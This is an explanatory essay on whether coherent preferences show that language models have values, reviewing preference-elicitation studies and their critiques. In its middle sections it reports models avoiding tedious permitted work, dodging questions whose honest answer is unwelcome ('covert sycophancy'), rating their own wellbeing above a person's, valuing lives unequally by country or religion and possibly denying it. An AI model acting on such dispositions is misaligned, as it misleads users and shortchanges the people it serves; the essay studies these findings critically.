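# Whether coherent preferences are necessary or sufficient for attributing values to a language model

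## What are coherent preferences, and what would it mean for a model to have values?

Coherent preferences fit a single ranking of the options from best to worst, with no gaps or loops. Economists use the idea to describe shoppers and investors, and philosophers use it to say what a rational agent would be like. In recent years researchers have applied it to large language models. They ask a model a long series of questions, each offering two outcomes, and check whether the answers are coherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the answers of large models mostly are, and took this as a sign that the models have values of their own. Before testing the claim, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe a rival view that a language model generates likely text and has nothing evaluative at its core.

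### Rankings, cycles and utility numbers

A preference relation records which of two options a chooser ranks above the other, for each pair it ranks. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

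Suppose a chooser compares four outcomes two at a time: a town gets clean drinking water (W), a library reopens (L), someone receives a pet parrot (P), and a train runs an hour late (T). Across the six pairs, the chooser picks W over L, P and T; L over P and T; and P over T. These choices fit the ranking W, L, P, T. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Here the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 work, and so do 900, 12, 11 and −5, because only the order matters.

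If the chooser instead picks the parrot over the clean water and its other five answers stay the same, it ranks W above L, L above P, and P above W, which is a preference cycle. No assignment of numbers fits these answers, because W's number would have to be greater than L's, L's greater than P's, and P's greater than W's, which would make W's number greater than itself. Some answers can be reversed without creating a cycle. If the chooser had switched only its answer on the library and the parrot, which are neighbours in the original ranking, the result would be a different ranking (W, P, L, T).

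The example illustrates a general theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function for a finite set of options exists if and only if the preferences over them are complete and transitive. Dean's lecture notes for economists, *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (2015), give the same result. For a finite list of outcomes, then, saying that a chooser has coherent preferences is equivalent to saying that a utility function describes the chooser. The function's numbers rank the outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now beats the first. To measure distances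 between outcomes, researchers ask about gambles. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This method requires the expected-utility axioms, which assume more than completeness and transitivity.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks, because it allows indifference but rules out gaps, where a person has no judgement about how two options compare. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, without judging the two losses equal (the case is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). A forced choice that allows only the answers "A" and "B" hides this difference. If a preference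 is only a disposition to choose, preferences are complete wherever the chooser has to choose. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and in that case someone could answer every question and still lack a preference between some of the options.

Some studies add a further condition, monotonicity, which requires that giving an option more of what makes it attractive never lowers the probability that the chooser picks it. Ajayi and colleagues test this by comparing seven versions of an outcome, each with more of the attractive feature than the one before, against the same rival. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth rate were 0.48 instead of 0.65, the series would fail because the fifth version would win less often than the fourth. Completeness and transitivity don't rule out such a dip. A chooser that ranks two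 new wells above three, and three above one, has an odd ranking, but it is complete and transitive, and utility numbers can represent it. The dip becomes a cycle only if the chooser also prefers the improved version, A+, to the original, A, when comparing them directly. It then prefers A+ to A, A to the rival B, and B to A+.

### How a language model comes to answer "A"

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model until it predicts a vast body of human writing well, then adjust it again using feedback on which answers are better. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict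 language model preferences* that the writing comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and the feedback from many annotators who may not share a standard either. When a researcher asks a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, its "choice" depends on the probabilities of two tokens. If these are 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B", ten repetitions might give seven As and three Bs. The probabilities depend on the entire text of the question, so rewording it or reversing the order of the options can shift them.

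Mazeika and colleagues deal with this by asking a model each question repeatedly, in most experiments ten times in each order, and pooling the results. An outcome that wins nine times out of ten when it comes first and six times out of ten when it comes second scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. A model that answers "A" all twenty times gives each outcome 0.5. They interpret that pattern as the model's way of expressing indifference. They support this reading by reporting that a utility function fitted to the pooled answers predicts other choices markedly better than one fitted without pooling. The improvement is evidence that the pattern tends to occur when two outcomes are close in utility. In any single case, though, a score of 0.5 doesn't show whether the model compared the outcomes and found them equal or never compared them.

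### Choices with noise in them

Probabilistic answers need a probabilistic version of a ranking. A random utility model gives each option a score, adds random noise at every comparison, and predicts that the chooser picks the option with the higher noisy score. The idea comes from the psychology of judgement. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions, two specimens of handwriting for instance, does not always reach the same verdict. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the score of an option x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

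P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Give the library a mean of 3, the parrot a mean of 2, and both a variance of 1. The gap of 1, divided by √2, is about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The chooser picks the library roughly three times in four.

Chawla and colleagues start instead from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score θ and no separate variance:

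P(x over y) = e^θ(x) / (e^θ(x) + e^θ(y))

With this formula, scores of 3 and 2 give 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. The two formulas behave similarly, and the main practical difference is that Thurstone's allows some options to be noisier than others.

Under either formula, a chooser with a perfect underlying ranking can produce a cycle. If the clean water has a mean of 4 and the same variance, the Thurstone formula puts its chance of beating the parrot at 0.92. If every answer draws fresh noise, one round of questions about water, library and parrot ends in a cycle about one time in ten. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle one time in four, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In both models the option with the higher mean score wins more than half of its comparisons, so over many rounds the majority answers settle into a ranking. A cycle that persists among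 the majority answers needs an explanation other than this kind of noise.

Fitting scores to a model's answers proves little by itself, because a computer can find best-fitting scores for any set of answers, even cyclic ones. The important test is how well those scores predict comparisons that weren't used in the fitting. Even a good fit doesn't show what process produced the answers. Thurstone called his own scale "at best an artificial construct" and left open whether the underlying process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. Chawla and colleagues take a similar position on language models. When they say a model has preferences, they mean that it behaves as if preference orderings had generated its behaviour, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

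### What would count as a value

In the psychological sense used here, a system's values are what it cares about, whether or not those things are worth caring about. This usage is neutral on whether the system is conscious. As a working definition, a value is a lasting evaluative attitude that guides choice across situations. Someone who values honesty returns extra change and also corrects a mistake that flattered her, though the two situations have little else in common. Ajayi and colleagues similarly say that a model whose character is more than superficial role-play has stable values and preferences across situations and over time. Theories of desire disagree about what else having a value requires.

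A single preference is not enough to show that a model has a particular value. A model that picks the library over the parrot might care about learning, dislike birds, or have chosen by chance, and we would need to see more of its choices to tell which.

Stated opinions are distinct from both preferences and values. A habitual liar can say that honesty is important, and a language model can write the same sentence on request and then write its opposite. Forced-choice answers are closer to stated opinions than the word "choice" suggests, because the model's answer does not bring about the outcome it picks. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people actually choose, such as what they buy. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences by asking the model what it prefers.

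For a language model, the most troublesome distinction is between valuing something and having a belief about what is valuable. A historian of Roman religion could rank hundreds of sacrifices by how well they would have pleased Jupiter, with no cycles in the ranking, and care nothing for Jupiter, because her ranking records facts about the Romans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preferences from matters of fact and from impersonal claims of the form "X is better than Y", because a preference is an agent's evaluation. A model trained on human writing has had ample opportunity to learn which outcomes people rank above others, so its consistent answers might express its own ranking or accurately report other people's.

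### Sufficiency and necessity

The inference from coherence to values, and the reverse inference from incoherence to their absence, come to two separate claims:

- Sufficiency: if a model's choices are coherent, the model has values.
- Necessity: if a model's choices are not coherent, the model has no values.

Coherent preferences might be necessary for attributing values to a model, or sufficient, and neither claim implies the other. Each claim can be read as constitutive, about what values are, or as evidential, about what an observer may conclude from the model's choices. People who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes using different readings.

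| | Constitutive reading | Evidential reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | To have coherent preferences is already to have values. A single coherent chooser without values refutes this. | Coherent choices are strong evidence of values. To refute this, one must show that systems without values often choose coherently too. |
| Necessity | Nothing can have values unless its preferences are coherent. A single incoherent chooser with values refutes this. | Incoherent choices are strong evidence that values are absent. To refute this, one must show that systems with values are often incoherent too. |

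Philosophers have defended constitutive claims about human beings. Donald Davidson compared "preferred to" with "longer than" and asked what it would mean to measure length with a number if length were not transitive. He took transitivity to be part of what preference means, which points towards the constitutive reading of necessity, though getting from preferences to values takes a further step. On sufficiency, Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* denies that theorems linking preferences to utility functions can establish what an agent's utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* take an intermediate position. They accept that an agent might satisfy every axiom of such a theorem and have preferences quite disconnected from her actual desires, but the best explanation of her orderly choices would still seem to be that the utility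 function captures those desires. This gives up the constitutive claim and keeps the evidential one. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, uses wording that fits both claims. It says that coherent preferences "reflect a meaningful notion of value", as if by definition, and elsewhere that its findings "suggest" that value systems have emerged.

Coherence can be strong evidence that a model has values without being sufficient for having them, just as a wet street is good evidence of rain even though street-cleaning lorries also wet streets. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems without values are also coherent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is 30 per cent confident that a model has values and thinks 90 per cent of systems with values would pass a given coherence test. If 5 per cent of systems without values would also pass, a pass should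 raise her confidence to about 89 per cent. If 30 per cent of them would pass, it should raise her confidence only to about 56 per cent. The significance of a failure also depends on how often systems with values pass. If the pass rate for systems without values is 30 per cent, a failure should lower her confidence to about 6 per cent when 90 per cent of systems with values would pass, but only to about 23 per cent when half of them would.

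## Why have researchers said that language models have coherent values?

The claim rests mainly on one large experiment. Mazeika and colleagues reported it in a preprint in February 2025 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested whether a model's answers to thousands of separate questions were consistent enough for a utility function to describe, and whether that function also predicted the model's other behavior. In August 2026, a second group repeated the central measurement with models that had to carry out the tasks they chose.

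### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, including gifts ("You receive a kayak"), chores, and world events such as an asteroid impact or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. A few concern AI directly, such as Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the world, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state of the world it would prefer. They tested 18 models that anyone can download and five proprietary ones, all from 2024 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several sizes of Meta's Llama.

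The researchers asked each model about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, roughly 7 per cent, and collected ten answers for each order of the two outcomes. A program began with random pairs and fitted Thurstone's random utility model to the answers. It then chose more pairs in batches, favouring those whose estimated scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far, and fitted the scores again after each batch. The final fit gave every outcome a mean and a variance. The researchers tested this fit on randomly chosen pairs that the program had not used for fitting.

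### Few cycles and a good fit

Mazeika and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, as a rough measure of scale. Models with higher scores were more decisive. GPT-4o chose its favoured outcome in 90.3 per cent of its answers on average. A program that answered at random reached 58.7 per cent, because twenty random answers seldom split exactly ten and ten. The researchers treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but the proxy is loose because a model forced to choose must pick an outcome even when it has no ranking of the two.

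To test transitivity, they drew triples of outcomes at random and counted preference cycles. Coin-flip answers would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The paper reports that the cycle rate fell as models grew and dropped below 1 per cent in the largest. The NeurIPS version gives the logarithm of the cycle probability as −0.484 for its baseline, a random program, and −1.61 for GPT-4o. On the base-10 scale used in its plot, these are about 33 per cent and 2.5 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why the random program exceeds 25 per cent, and the claim of less than 1 per cent must rest on models other than GPT-4o. Even so, GPT-4o produced cycles about a tenth as often as coin flips would.

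The fitted scores correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o would favour in 92.0 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for the random program. Across the models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores.

These numbers rule out random answering, but they don't require a fine-grained ranking. A chooser could sort the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, from disasters to triumphs, always prefer the higher tier, and toss a coin between outcomes in the same tier. Perfectly fitted scores would predict about 92 per cent of its choices, its average confidence would be about 93 per cent, and fewer than 1 per cent of its triples would form cycles. An easy comparison, such as an asteroid impact against a kayak, counts as much towards the result as a close one, such as a horse against a kayak.

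The rankings also stayed stable when the researchers changed how they presented the questions. In tests of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The fitted scores correlated strongly across all these versions. Later studies with stricter tests found less coherence.

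### Gambles, means to an end, and a burning museum

Ranking outcomes might be an isolated skill, so Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utility numbers carry over to other kinds of question, beginning with gambles. They asked models to compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes, and used the answers to give each lottery its own score. Under the expected-utility axioms, that score should equal the probability-weighted average of the scores of its prizes. If $100 scores 1 and $0 scores −1, the even lottery should score 0, and a fitted score of 0.3 would be an error of 0.3. The average error fell steeply as models' MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.87). It also fell as MMLU scores rose, though less steeply, when models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the researchers compared the score for a Democrat winning the 2028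 presidential election with the weighted scores of the individual candidates.

The researchers also tested whether models rate some outcomes highly because of what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70 per cent chance of the promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent. If the promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, then working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. More capable models' scores came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the match was much worse and no longer improved with capability. They conclude that models value some outcomes as means to an end. The results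 also fit a simpler explanation, that the models learned from human writing that people approve of hard work and of promotions, without deriving one judgement from the other.

In the test closest to behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering a choice between "A" and "B". One question asked which one painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They separately fitted utilities to the outcomes in which each painting survives. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time, which is far above chance for a question with many possible answers. The researchers took the rise in this rate with model size as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

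Critics replied that the museum test compares two ways of asking the same question, since no painting is in danger and nothing in the prompt suggests a real emergency. Mazeika answered that what a language model says is, in effect, what it does. Writing is indeed the only action available to a model without tools. But a person's answer to a party question about a burning museum is also an action, and it may be a poor predictor of what she would save from a real fire.

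Finally, the researchers examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a description of an outcome. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to predict the outcome's fitted utility. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three Llama models they compared, the probe's predictions of the model's choices were close to chance. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities themselves. So the larger model's activations contain information about how it will rank an outcome, though a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

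### The argument in steps

Mazeika and colleagues don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. When large models choose between pairs of outcomes, their pooled answers are decisive, contain few cycles, and fit a single set of scores well.
2. Random answering does not produce this pattern.
3. If preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function represents them.
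4. So a utility function approximately represents the preferences that large models state.
5. That function also helps to predict how models rate gambles and means to an end and what they name in free text, and a probe can largely recover it from the activations of a large model.
6. A system that a utility function describes in these ways has a value system. **(No experiment in the paper tests this step directly.)**
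7. Therefore "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

Experiments support premises 1, 2 and 5, and premise 3 is a theorem. Premise 6 is the step from a coherent ranking to a value. A direct test of it would check whether systems that have values pass the coherence tests and systems that lack them fail. The paper's only clear example of a system without values is the random program. Its failure doesn't show how often other systems without values would pass, such as one that had only learned which outcomes people tend to prefer.

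Two of the paper's own findings show why that gap matters. The first is that larger models have more similar utilities, even when the models come from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this. They acknowledge that it could be called training-data bias, but argue that utilities have far more structure than simple biases and make utility-maximising behaviour possible. But an accurate summary of people's preferences would also have a lot of structure.

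For the second finding, the researchers mapped political views by having a language model answer as various American politicians and fitting utilities to the answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A model doesn't acquire Trump's values by producing Trump-like rankings on request, so premise 6 needs to distinguish the model's own preferences from those of a character it plays. Counting only the answers a model gives without an assigned role may not be enough, because developers train models to answer as a helpful assistant, which may also be a role.

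Premise 6 could also be true by definition. The NeurIPS version says that its results show for the first time that language models "have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense". If having values in this sense only means having preferences that a utility function fits, the conclusion restates premise 4. But the paper also says that AIs are acquiring their own goals and that some value themselves above humans, and neither claim follows just from a utility function fitting their preferences well.

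### What changed between the two versions

The remark about a decision-theoretic sense is new in the NeurIPS version. It limits what "values" means, but it also presents the results as establishing that values exist, where the preprint mostly uses "suggest". Other changes are more cautious. The NeurIPS version drops "genuine" from the phrase "the emergence of genuine internal utilities" in the preprint's conclusion. It adds the random program and an appendix that describes utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds, which assumes that the agent has values. It also moves the tests of instrumental value and free-text choice, along with the exchange rates between lives, from the main text to the appendices. The claim that value systems emerge in a meaningful sense remains in the abstract.

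In a new passage on limitations, Mazeika and colleagues call utilities "necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value". They mean that a utility function may leave out part of what an agent values, such as moral rules that no benefit can outweigh. A utility function can express an absolute ban on lying, for example, only with awkward devices such as infinite penalties. They don't concede that an agent could have a utility function and value nothing, so the passage doesn't answer whether coherence is sufficient for having values.

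### How many American lives for one Japanese life?

The same method produced the paper's most provocative numbers. To measure how a model trades one good against another, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that describe a quantity of something, such as a number of lives in a particular country or a number of years of good health for a particular person. For each good X they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

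U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Two quantities are valued equally when their utilities are equal. Suppose a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, while b is 0 for American lives and 2.3 for Japanese ones. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3. Ten American lives have a utility of ln(10), which is also about 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life.

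That is roughly the rate the researchers report for GPT-4o. They also found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They call these patterns morally concerning biases and add that the model may deny them if asked directly. The researchers inferred the rates from many separate comparisons and a fitted curve, and they discarded cases where the curve fitted badly.

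Critics in online discussions of the preprint first objected that its question is about which piece of news is better. Each outcome is presented as an observation, and the respondent chooses which implied state of the world is preferable. But news about a rescue also carries information about the danger. Suppose doctors save one person in Nigeria and another in the United States from dying of malaria. The Nigerian case is clearly good news, because malaria is common there and the surprise is that the patient survived. The American case is more ambiguous, because it may mean that malaria is spreading in a country where it is rare. Someone who cares equally about both patients could reasonably prefer the first report. Fitting a curve to many such answers would then give American lives a lower value, even though the person values both equally.

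Mazeika replied that the team had chosen this wording deliberately, so that models would evaluate whole states of the world against an assumed baseline. He added that the team had also run the terminal illness experiment with the words "would otherwise die", in case the answers reflected differences in healthcare between countries, and the size of the utilities hardly changed. This check removes one source of confusion but leaves open what else a rescue implies about the country where it happened. The reply also concedes much of the objection, because if models were evaluating whole states of the world, the resulting number isn't the value of a life considered on its own, which is how most readers would understand "the value of Lives in the United States". The NeurIPS version acknowledges a related problem. The prompts set no common baseline, so a model that already believes cancer has been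 cured may give little utility to hearing that it has. The paper reports little distortion from this in practice.

Another objection was that the exchange rates depend on the question's wording. The original question doesn't say that choosing one outcome prevents the other. Critics argued that if answers shift when a prompt says this, the rates don't come from a single utility function that the model uses across contexts. Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer, and argued that a change in the implied situation can legitimately change the utilities. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function. As evidence, he reported that when models reason in writing before answering, the exchange rates move much closer to 1, meaning that lives in different countries count about equally. He compared the two sets of results to the fast and slow thinking that psychologists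 describe in people, and maintained that models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, though these depend on how much computation goes into the judgement. He said the team would add the result to the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't contain it.

If the result holds, it counts against treating the ten-to-one rate as a value in the working sense of a lasting attitude that guides choice across situations, because the preference mostly disappears when the model reasons before answering. The near-equal rate might be a better candidate, but it would need to hold under further changes of wording. It too has a rival explanation, since a model that reasons in writing may recognise that the question concerns discrimination and give the answer that its training rewarded. The evidence does support a coherent pattern under each condition, but the two patterns have different contents.

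### Models that had to do what they chose

In the experiments so far, a model's answer had no consequences for the model or anyone else. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to give it one in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each prompt, they offered the model two tasks and told it to write its choice on the first line and then begin that task. The design adapts a method from experimental economics, where participants receive what they pick and so have a reason to choose honestly.

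Wang and colleagues tested whether models are averse to tedium by letting them choose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. Three kinds of task were mechanical (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms). A model that was only avoiding effort would prefer the short version of both. To separate tedium from length, they compared mechanical and creative tasks that needed similar amounts of output. Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was mechanical. This gap widened with general capability among models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83 across nine models). The evidence was weaker for the nine models that don't, where the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

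In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting, ethical judgement and relationship advice, and added 20 that they called leisure questions. They made these by letting models write about anything they liked, then having a model invent questions that would lead to such essays. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine human categories. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements scored low with all 20 models.

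A further analysis covered 514 questions, which the models labelled for 15 features. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means that such a question would be chosen over an otherwise equal one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving bad news by choosing another question. The labels are a weak point, since models disagreed moderately about which questions had which features, and the choices may reflect something else that tends to accompany unwelcome truths.

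The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations. Models tended to favour tasks from professional, scientific and technical services over tasks from real estate. They agreed with one another less about these tasks than they had about the questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. One example is an aversion to tedious work, which companies want models to do and training often rewards. The evidence that the preferences are emergent is indirect, because the researchers had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training and so couldn't see when a preference appeared. The aversion to tedious work, for instance, could come from the way people write about such work.

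The study strengthens premise 1, because the model's choices now determine what it does next. It gives less support to premise 6. Paying experimental subjects helps reveal their preferences because people care about money. Making a model perform its chosen task reveals its preferences in the same way only if the model cares which task it performs, which is part of what the experiment would need to show. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

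The researchers also measured cycles, and on the Quora questions more capable models produced fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. But they compared questions only within 20 separate groups of ten, so a low cycle rate shows consistency within each group and leaves open whether one ranking covers all 200 questions.

Many models also favoured an option because of where it appeared. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B preferred whichever option came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1 between otherwise equal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points. On average, the bias was smaller in models that reason before they answer.

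Mazeika and colleagues interpret such habits as indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always chose the car. This suggests that GPT-4o was nearly indifferent between $3,000 and the car. Llama's bias is harder to explain this way. It was worth 964 points, so a task that the model otherwise favoured by 600 points would still lose about nine times in ten if it came second. Position could therefore override a strong preference as well as decide between options that the model valued about equally.

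Wang and colleagues removed position effects when they estimated the strength of preferences but kept them when they counted cycles, because they considered choices that form a cycle incoherent whatever the cause. When they excluded the models with the strongest biases, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60, and a second measure, based only on the models' rank order, was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the remaining 13 models showed no reliable link between capability and coherence.

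## How coherent are language models when the tests are made stricter?

Two features of the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues made it easier for a model to look coherent. They drew outcomes at random, so many comparisons had an obvious answer, and they pooled each model's answers over both orders of the options before looking for cycles. In 2026, four research groups ran harder tests, and some of their headline figures are much worse. In one study, only about 60 per cent of the series of choices passed, and in another, swapping the two options nearly always changed the result. The inconsistency is real, but much of the gap between the old and new figures comes from differences in what each group counts as a failure.

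### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the earlier experiment and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They call the result a value ladder. One ladder starts from "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its lowest step describes a faint flicker of contentment, and its highest describes happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. The researchers revised 35 ladders after human review, then had a second model, GPT-5.5, audit all 146, and kept 100. The audit included a check that each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders passed this check outright and 115 were inconclusive, but the researchers did not drop a ladder for an inconclusive result alone.

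Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death, asking each question ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 series of seven win rates per model. A series passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Across 16 configurations (some models were tested twice, with reasoning on and off), an average of 59.5 per cent of series passed. The lowest score was 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had received only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. In one failed series, from the happiness ladder, the fully trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the happiness over the alligator less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

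When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time. So most of the failures are inconsistencies among the models' own choices, not disagreements with the researchers about what makes an outcome attractive.

The gap between 97.3 and 59.5 per cent exaggerates the difference, though, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole series, each with six chances to fail. If falls occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean a fall at about one step in twelve. The direct comparisons give a similar result when scored the same way, with models answering every question about a ladder correctly in 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54 per cent.

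A win rate can also fall without producing a preference cycle. If the fourth step beats the alligator 80 per cent of the time and the fifth beats it 70 per cent of the time, the model still prefers both to the alligator. A cycle requires the rate to cross one half, say from 55 to 45 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues define two measures that would help to separate these cases. One is for series that cross one half more than once, and the other is for falls too large to be sampling error. They report no values for either, so the number of true cycles is unknown.

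The researchers also set the models' temperature to 0, so that they always choose the most probable token. When the models answer without reasoning, ten repetitions of the same question should then give nearly identical answers, and a win rate will usually be 0, 0.5 or 1. A rate of 0.5 would mean that the model's answer depends on which option comes first. A fall from 1 to 0.5 would show that the order of the options started to matter at the higher step, which is a smaller fault than a reversed preference. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were near 0 or 1, not 0.5, which suggests that order explains only some of the falls.

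In another respect the measure is too lenient. A model that answers "A" to everything has a win rate of 0.5 at every step, so its rate never falls and it scores 100 per cent. A model that always rejects the ladder's outcome, whatever the step, also scores 100 per cent. This affects how to read the top of the table. Opus 4.6's average win rates stayed almost flat from the bottom of the ladders to the top, and with reasoning on, a statistical test found an upward trend in only 58 per cent of its series, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its consistency may come from comparisons so lopsided that no step could tip them. The partly trained GLM-4.5 shows the opposite pattern. The same test found an upward trend in 87.4 per cent of its series, yet only a tenth of them rose without a dip. (An appendix blames the low score on a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to square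 with that result.)

On the ladders, more capable models were not reliably more coherent, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence grows with capability. Without reasoning, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent (Nano), 54.1 per cent (Mini) and 41.3 per cent (the full model). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored even with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, may make the smaller model more coherent, but they did not test this.

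Reasoning had a clearer effect. It raised the scores of five of the six models tested with and without it. GPT-5.4 Nano's score rose the most, from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid's fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, 68 per cent of series about life and species passed, against 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that random noise would have affected all subjects equally, and that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in human writing about freedom and religion. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because few ladders were left after the audit: one for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for life and species. Random noise could also affect subjects unequally, since it has the most effect where two options are close.

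### Swapping the two options

Position bias is easier to see in a study that analysed the two orders separately. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violates one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. One block of seven wrongs includes a driver swerving to run over a squirrel (physical care), a morgue employee eating pizza off a corpse (sanctity), and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for the rival team (loyalty).

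Seven wrongs make 21 pairs. With six blocks, two orders and five models, the researchers had 60 sets of 21 choices. They did not sample answers. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token, so no sampling error enters the results. They then applied three standards to each set:

- **Weak:** some single ranking exists such that, in every pair, the model gives the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least one half. 36 of the 60 sets passed.
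- **Decisive:** the same, with a probability of at least nine tenths. 8 passed.
- **Mixture:** the probabilities could have come from drawing a complete ranking at random for each question and answering from it. 13 passed.

Passing in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. The 21 either-or choices among seven items can come out in 2²¹ (2,097,152) ways, and only 7! (5,040) of these correspond to a ranking. Random choices would therefore produce a ranking 0.24 per cent of the time, and would probably fail in all 60 sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets, while Llama 4 passed in 4.

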